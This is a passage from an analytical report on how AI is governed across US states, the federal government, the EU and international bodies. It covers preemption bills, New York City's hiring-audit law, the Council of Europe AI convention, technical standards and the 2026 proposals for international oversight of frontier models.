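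Bullock's longer list depends on how courts would read "specifically regulating", a phrase that no existing preemption statute uses. A court could consider only the subject a state law names, or it could consider what the law does in practice. Bullock expects the second approach and cites a Supreme Court case on pig slaughter. Federal law barred states from adding rules for slaughterhouses, so California banned the sale of certain meat instead. The Court struck down the ban because it worked as "a command to slaughterhouses". A chatbot law that a company can obey only by retraining its model might fail for the same reason, even if the law mentions only companies that offer chatbots.

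The draft would centralise rules more than enforcement. State attorneys general could bring cases alongside the federal government and ask for the companies' confidential reports. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, would license the auditors. Its authorised budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year. EU harmonisation likewise leaves much enforcement to member states.

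In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It bars states and their subdivisions from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names existing California, New York and Illinois statutes as the clause's targets.

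### After the midterms

Neither proposal had become law when Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

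On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to "floor preemption". States could keep or pass laws more protective than the federal one, and the Act would override only weaker state laws. This would address the complaint that the June draft turned the existing floor into a ceiling. But companies would still face much of the variation between state laws that they want to end, and someone would have to decide which of two differently designed laws protects people more.

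Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, considers strong federal legislation much more likely after the election, but Democrats would still need to compromise. On the morning after the vote, Hashim wrote that Democrats could end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even with those totals, Democrats would need four Republican senators to pass most bills, and eleven Republican senators and 29 House Republicans to override a Trump veto.

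### One model in fifty states

Suppose a company in San Francisco trains one large model and sells it in every state. California, New York and Illinois each make and enforce their own rules about how the company manages the model's risks. Congress could override these rules but has not. An employer in Denver that uses the model to sort job applications must follow Colorado's law. People in Ohio bear the risks of the company's decisions but had no vote on the state safety laws that govern those decisions.

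The cost to the company depends less on the number of laws than on how similar they are. Where several states set different deadlines for the same report, the company can meet all of them by following the shortest. If it reports every incident within 72 hours, and within 24 when someone's life is in immediate danger, it meets the deadlines in all three frontier laws. A fourth state with a 10-day limit would add little more than another form to file. Costs would rise if each state required a different kind of test, and rise faster if one state required what another prohibited. So far the frontier laws are mostly similar. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the three states coordinated them deliberately. If so, they solved part of the coordination dilemma without Congress.

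A large state's rule can become the national norm. California's market is too big for a leading developer to abandon, and training a separate model for Californians would cost far more than complying everywhere, so the developer applies the strictest rule to its one model. Political scientists call this the California effect, after the state's car exhaust standards. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects it to happen with frontier AI, as it did when companies applied the EU's data protection rules worldwide.

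The effect has limits. People in Ohio can read a safety framework published for California, but Ohio's officials learn nothing from an incident report filed in Sacramento. Companies can also limit their compliance with some rules to one state. An employer can send Colorado's notices only to Colorado applicants, for example, so rules about using AI should spread less readily than rules about building it. State laws can also spread by imitation. Bullock finds that the June draft copied some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's.

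### One federal rule or many state rules

The best argument for a federal rule is that AI development in one state has spillovers in others. In an article quoted by DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan wrote that the most advanced systems "are built in one state and used in all 50". Under Hooghe and Marks's trade-off between scale and diversity, that favours a national rule for development. The federal government's greater capacity also supports a national rule. Bullock opposes the draft's broad preemption but argues that no state can match the federal government's experience in writing and administering complicated technical rules.

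The evidence on compliance costs is weaker. The CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Some 94 per cent of the estimate is therefore a forecast about adoption, based on the group's own assumptions, and provides little evidence of what companies spend on complying with different laws. The CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Such totals exaggerate the burden because they count modest laws alongside demanding ones. One Virginia law from 2026, for example, only requires a commission to study AI auditing.

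Defenders of state laws often cite Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". His argument only partly applies to AI. States have experimented, and Congress has learned from them, as the copied provisions show. Colorado tried a demanding law, reconsidered and replaced it without binding other states. But a lax rule for a frontier developer puts the rest of the country at risk, and a strict one imposes costs on it. Brandeis's argument works better for hiring or housing, where most of the people affected live in the state that made the rule and voters in different states may want different things.

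Federal inaction is the stronger reason to keep state laws, at least for now. The 2025 moratorium would have removed them and replaced them with almost nothing. Even the June draft would have blocked new state laws on AI development for three years, during which models may change greatly. Meanwhile, the executive branch has had to improvise. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. No state could have done this so quickly. Bullock objects that the department relied on powers never designed for AI and gave the company no due process.

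The evidence best supports a federal minimum standard for developing frontier models, with states free to regulate the models' use. This division would be hard to apply because many laws, including Colorado's, cover both development and use.

### New York City's hiring law

Cities can regulate AI too, within limits set by their state. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially helps an employer choose whom to hire or promote. The employer must have an independent bias audit from the past year, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. If the software selects 30 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the women's impact ratio is 30/50, or 0.6. The employer must publish this ratio, but the law sets no minimum.

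In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from only 13. They could not tell how many of the rest had broken the law, because an employer may decide that its software doesn't play a large enough part in hiring for the law to apply.

The city's enforcement has not resolved this. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency responsible for enforcement. The department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software, three-quarters of the calls were misrouted.

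The city has authority of its own, as multi-level governance theory would predict. It acted before any state passed a comparable frontier law, and the federal proposals would largely leave its rule alone because it regulates how AI is used. But the city made enforcement depend on complaints from applicants, who seldom know that software rejected them, and assigned it to an agency that missed most of what the state's auditors found.

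### Contacts between states and Europe

If multi-level governance theory is right, American states should deal directly with EU institutions, as European regions do. The US Constitution fits the state-centric view better, because states may not make treaties and need Congress's consent for agreements with foreign powers.

California has some direct contacts with Europe. The EU opened an office in San Francisco in 2022 to reach policymakers and technology companies, and in 2024 California's privacy agency signed a declaration of cooperation with CNIL, France's national data protection authority. Both are channels for exchanging information, and there is little sign that either has shaped an AI law. The GW Regulatory Studies Center sees the three states' frontier laws moving towards the EU's approach, but legislators facing the same problem can arrive at similar rules without talking to each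 other. This evidence gives the theory modest support, much less than Marks could show for European regions. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, suggests that the midterms could bring closer ties with Europe.

### Companies as regulators

Industry may matter as well as the levels of government. Wu (2025), in *Techno-Federalism*, compares the United States, where the states have led on AI regulation, with China, where the central government has more authority but local governments carry out policy and experiment with it. Wu finds that both systems are becoming fragmented and attributes this to industry self-governance. Technology companies build and supply the systems that governments want to regulate or use, and they can play one jurisdiction off against another. In China, private firms have helped to automate the courts, and digital platforms act as co-regulators alongside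 local authorities. Wu calls the result "techno-federalism", with industry as a third force beside central and local government.

American frontier AI laws support part of this. They require developers to publish safety frameworks that the developers write themselves, and in Illinois developers will also choose and pay their auditors. Companies therefore supply much of the rules' content, which an analysis of governments alone would miss.

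Wu's argument is less convincing if it means that companies have authority comparable to a government's. A company's internal policy becomes a binding public decision only when a law makes it enforceable. The industry lost the moratorium vote in the Senate and the veto fight in Connecticut, and Anthropic had to withdraw a model when the Commerce Department imposed export controls.

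## International bodies and agreements on AI

Above the level of the nation state and the EU, governments have produced a treaty that is not yet in force, a scientific panel, a discussion forum, several sets of principles and a network of institutes that test models. A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develops technical standards. No AI body at this level can inspect a developer, fine it or order a model off the market.

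| Body or instrument | Members | Task | Binding? Who enforces? | Status in late 2026 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | 21 signatories, including the EU and the US | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Will bind those that ratify; each sets up its own oversight | One ratification; not in force | II |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Assess the evidence on AI | No; nobody | Preliminary report published | II, inside the UN |
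| UN Global Dialogue | Governments, with companies and civil society taking part | Discuss AI governance | No; nobody | First met in July 2026 | II, inside the UN |
| OECD AI Principles | 38 OECD members and eight other countries | Set common principles and definitions | No; nobody | Revised in 2023–24 | II, inside the OECD |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven governments and the EU | Code of conduct and reporting framework for developers | No; companies report voluntarily | In use | II |
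| ISO/IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies | Write technical standards | Only where a law or contract says so | Active | II |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Founded by nine countries and the EU | Compare methods of testing models | No; nobody | Renamed in December 2025 | II, made up of government bodies |

Hooghe and Marks have not classified these bodies, but most fit Type II because they have one task and their memberships overlap. The UN is harder to place because it deals with almost every policy field, and Hooghe and Marks list it with the EU as an international example of Type I's non-overlapping membership. But the panel and the Dialogue each have one task within the UN, much like special districts within American states. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, also covers many fields, though AI is a narrow part of its work. The safety institutes' network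 has one task, but each member answers to its own government, much like the members of the EU's AI Board.

### Does advice count as governance?

Hooghe and Marks define governance as "binding decision making in the public sphere". By that definition, the UN's AI panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance are not governance, because neither makes binding decisions. The panel's members serve until February 2029 and publish a yearly report, according to Minkara. In a preliminary report released in July 2026, they warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (United Nations, 2026). The Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions, but its mandate is only "to discuss international cooperation" and share good practice, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*.

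*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) describes the OECD Principles as a political commitment without legal force. The same is true of the G20 text based on them and of the recommendation that 193 countries adopted at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture.

The strict definition is useful because it avoids treating the number of meetings as a measure of authority. But it leaves out the ways advice becomes part of law. In 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system. The Council of Europe convention repeats that definition almost word for word, and the EU AI Act uses a close variant. The OECD could not require anyone to adopt its definition, but the definition now helps determine which systems a binding law covers. Advisory bodies therefore contribute to making the rules, but they do not enforce them and cannot overrule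 other bodies.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Parties must apply the convention to AI that public authorities use, or that companies use on their behalf (Council of Europe, 2024). For other private uses, a party may either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the principles to companies, and Ukraine that it will take other measures. The convention excludes national defence, lets parties exempt national security work, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet available for use.

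The convention has no court of its own. Each party must choose its own independent oversight body and report to a conference of all the parties within two years. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and any party can leave with about three months' notice. An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so amending the convention will become harder as membership grows.

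The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry on the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only the EU's ratification, dated 15 May. No EU country had signed separately, so the three member states will probably have to come from outside the EU. Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are among the candidates. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) presents the 21 signatures as a sign of growing international commitment, but signing is weak evidence of commitment, since the United States signed on the first day and has not ratified.

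The convention will change little inside the EU. EU countries will apply EU rules among themselves, and the EU has declared that it will implement the convention's rules for companies through the AI Act. Two months after ratifying the convention, the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, and no international body had the power to review that decision.

The convention also lets a federal country ratify on terms that fit its constitution, provided the convention applies to its central government. If a matter falls under its states' authority and the constitution does not oblige them to legislate, the federal government need only inform them and encourage them to act. The United States could therefore ratify without requiring California or Texas to act. EU member states would give up more control. According to the ratification proposal reproduced by EU Monitor, if the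 conference of the parties gives the EU 27 votes, the Commission would cast all of them, with the Council involved in forming each position.

### How a voluntary standard becomes law

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI inside an organisation. It includes guidance on who is responsible for a system, how to assess its risks and how to review the results. The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI published it in December 2023. It is voluntary, though customers may ask a supplier for a certificate.

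Within months, the US state of Colorado cited the standard in a statute. Its 2024 act required companies using AI in consequential decisions to run a risk management programme, and named ISO/IEC 42001 as one benchmark for judging whether the programme was reasonable. The act also let a company that found and corrected its own violation rely on the standard in its defence. Colorado replaced the act before it took effect, so these provisions never applied.

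The European route is longer and begins when the Commission asks the European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard. They may adopt an international text or write their own. Once they adopt a standard, their national members must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. The Commission then decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal, and only a cited standard gives providers the presumption of compliance.

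The European committee did not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's rules on quality management. That standard helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect the health, safety and rights of other people, so the committee drafted a separate standard, prEN 18286. The international committee wrote ISO/IEC 42001, but legislators and officials elsewhere decided what legal force it would have.

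Committees write international AI standards, which gives influence to whoever can attend them. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an expert discussion published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Some participants said that ISO's process is hard for civil society and small organisations to enter, and that the EU's AI standards could become a worldwide norm that outsiders had little chance to shape. Participants disagreed about whether standards should contain human rights requirements, and one feared that making standards political would destroy the agreement between countries that standards depend on.

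### What flexibility costs

Task-specific bodies are easy to create and close. Hooghe and Marks cite figures showing that of 1,063 international organisations that existed in 1981, only 723 survived a decade later, while about 400 new ones appeared. That is a loss of 32 per cent, or about 3.8 per cent a year. By contrast, two-thirds of the American federal agencies that existed in 1923 were still active 50 years later, a loss of about 0.8 per cent a year.

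The comparison may overstate the normal rate, because the decade ended with the collapse of the Soviet bloc and of organisations such as Comecon, its economic union. A closure is also not always a failure. For example, the Global Partnership on AI, founded in 2020, joined forces with the OECD in 2024, which reduced duplication.

Turnover among international bodies is a problem for work that depends on expertise and trust. A developer has less reason to show confidential test results to a body that may soon disappear, and a government that dislikes a body can wait for it to lapse. The safety institutes have had a milder form of this problem. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institutes' international network then dropped "safety" from its name too. The network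 cannot stop its members' governments from changing their priorities.

### Counting instruments

*Decoding AI Governance*, a draft published by Microsoft and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include technology companies, sorts AI policy instruments into a "stack". Broad declarations are at the top, legislation is in the middle, and detailed technical standards are at the bottom. Tanner and colleagues report that the stack grew from eight layers in 2020 to 15 in 2025.

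These layers are kinds of document, not levels of government, and their number depends on how the drafters distinguish one kind from another. The growth in their number shows that AI policy has become more varied, but it is not evidence that authority has moved to higher levels of government.

Golpayegani and colleagues analysed 13 texts on AI that supranational bodies issued between 2018 and 2025. A legal researcher coded six by hand, and the team used software to search all 13 for recurring topics. They derived 157 concepts and grouped them into ten themes about what successful AI would look like. Eight of the texts came from the EU, so the results lean towards European concerns. Only one of the 13, the AI Act, was binding regulation. Agreement on themes is little evidence of who would prevail in a dispute.

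The draft's more practical idea is to link instruments through "anchors", shared texts that other instruments build on. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought the OECD's AI principles and definition came closest to a universal anchor. Such a text could make coordination easier, as a central hub does, because each jurisdiction would compare its rules only with the anchor. The participants also warned that naming too many anchors would defeat the purpose.

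### The Brussels effect and its rival

The EU may influence the rest of the world more than any of these bodies, because companies want to sell in its market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. Companies may apply EU rules everywhere, as in the California effect, and other governments may copy EU law, as California and Brazil did to some extent with data protection. Both affect people outside the EU, who had no vote on the EU's rules.

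Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the AI Act will repeat the success of EU data protection law. Data protection dealt with a familiar problem, privacy, while the risks of AI are so uncertain that no regulator can be confident that it has found the right rule. Companies may also welcome some regulation because it helps customers trust their products, and the AI market may be less concentrated than the market for internet platforms. The Act is largely procedural and leaves much open, so other countries have a less complete model to copy.

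Crum thinks that "experimentalist governance", a theory developed by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, fits better. In this theory, no central body sets the rules. Independent jurisdictions face the same problem, try their own solutions, watch one another's results and copy selectively. On this view, the EU is one of several experimenters and should expect to learn from the others. Crum treats the two theories as points on a spectrum, not as opposites.

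Crum was judging what was likely before most of the Act applied, and later events only partly support the argument. The EU did revise its law in 2026, as experimentalist governance would suggest, but mainly because of its own delays, not because another country had found something better. The point about market structure is also weak for the most capable models, because only a few companies train them and regional versions would be expensive to build. The Brussels effect is therefore more plausible for the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Experimentalist governance seems to describe hiring software better, since a supplier can adjust it for each country.

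### The 2026 proposals for stronger bodies

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported it at its launch, according to the Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The leaders want mandatory testing of the most advanced models and raise the possibility of an international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Four days after the launch, 26 countries had joined, but not the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

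Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has separately proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report in the Wall Street Journal article *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that the leaders behind these efforts regard Washington as reluctant to confront AI's risks. Støre said he heard the American president treat beating China as the only thing that mattered.

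Two later efforts are less demanding. In Paris on 9 November, governments, researchers and leading AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). Three weeks later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain will pursue it through its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. That brings the two most important governments into the talks, but either can weaken the text because the G20 works by consensus.

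An oversight body without the United States and China as members could not inspect companies in those countries. Its members could still make testing a condition of selling in their own markets, which would amount to a Brussels effect created by treaty. Success would depend on their share of the world market and on whether they all kept to the condition when a developer threatened to leave.

### Who decides what these bodies may do

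*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) draws on public documents and on attendance at UN and other meetings up to mid-2025. Companies and campaigners take part in many of these meetings, but Natorski concludes, as a state-centric scholar would expect, that states still decide what goes on the agenda, what the texts contain and how to carry them out.

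American conduct in 2026 fits this reading. When the UN General Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February, the United States demanded a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States does cooperate when it can set the terms. Sabbah and Uziel (2026) describe its Pax Silica initiative, in which eight partner countries work with it on the supply chain for computing, in *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*.

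The United States lost the UN vote, however, by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, so a major power could not stop the panel from being created. The defeat is weaker evidence of limits on such a power's influence than it looks, because the panel can only advise, and a government that ignores its reports faces no legal penalty. States may have let Washington lose so easily because little depended on the vote.

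The EU is the only party to have ratified the AI convention, and its Commission can fine American developers, yet it is not a state. Anyone who claims that major powers control international AI policy has to count the EU among them, which concedes much of what Hooghe and Marks argued about Europe.

Older treaties also provide some authority that AI-specific bodies lack. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights by using facial recognition to find and arrest him. The judgment was binding, but Russia had already left the Council of Europe, and the court had no practical means of making it comply.
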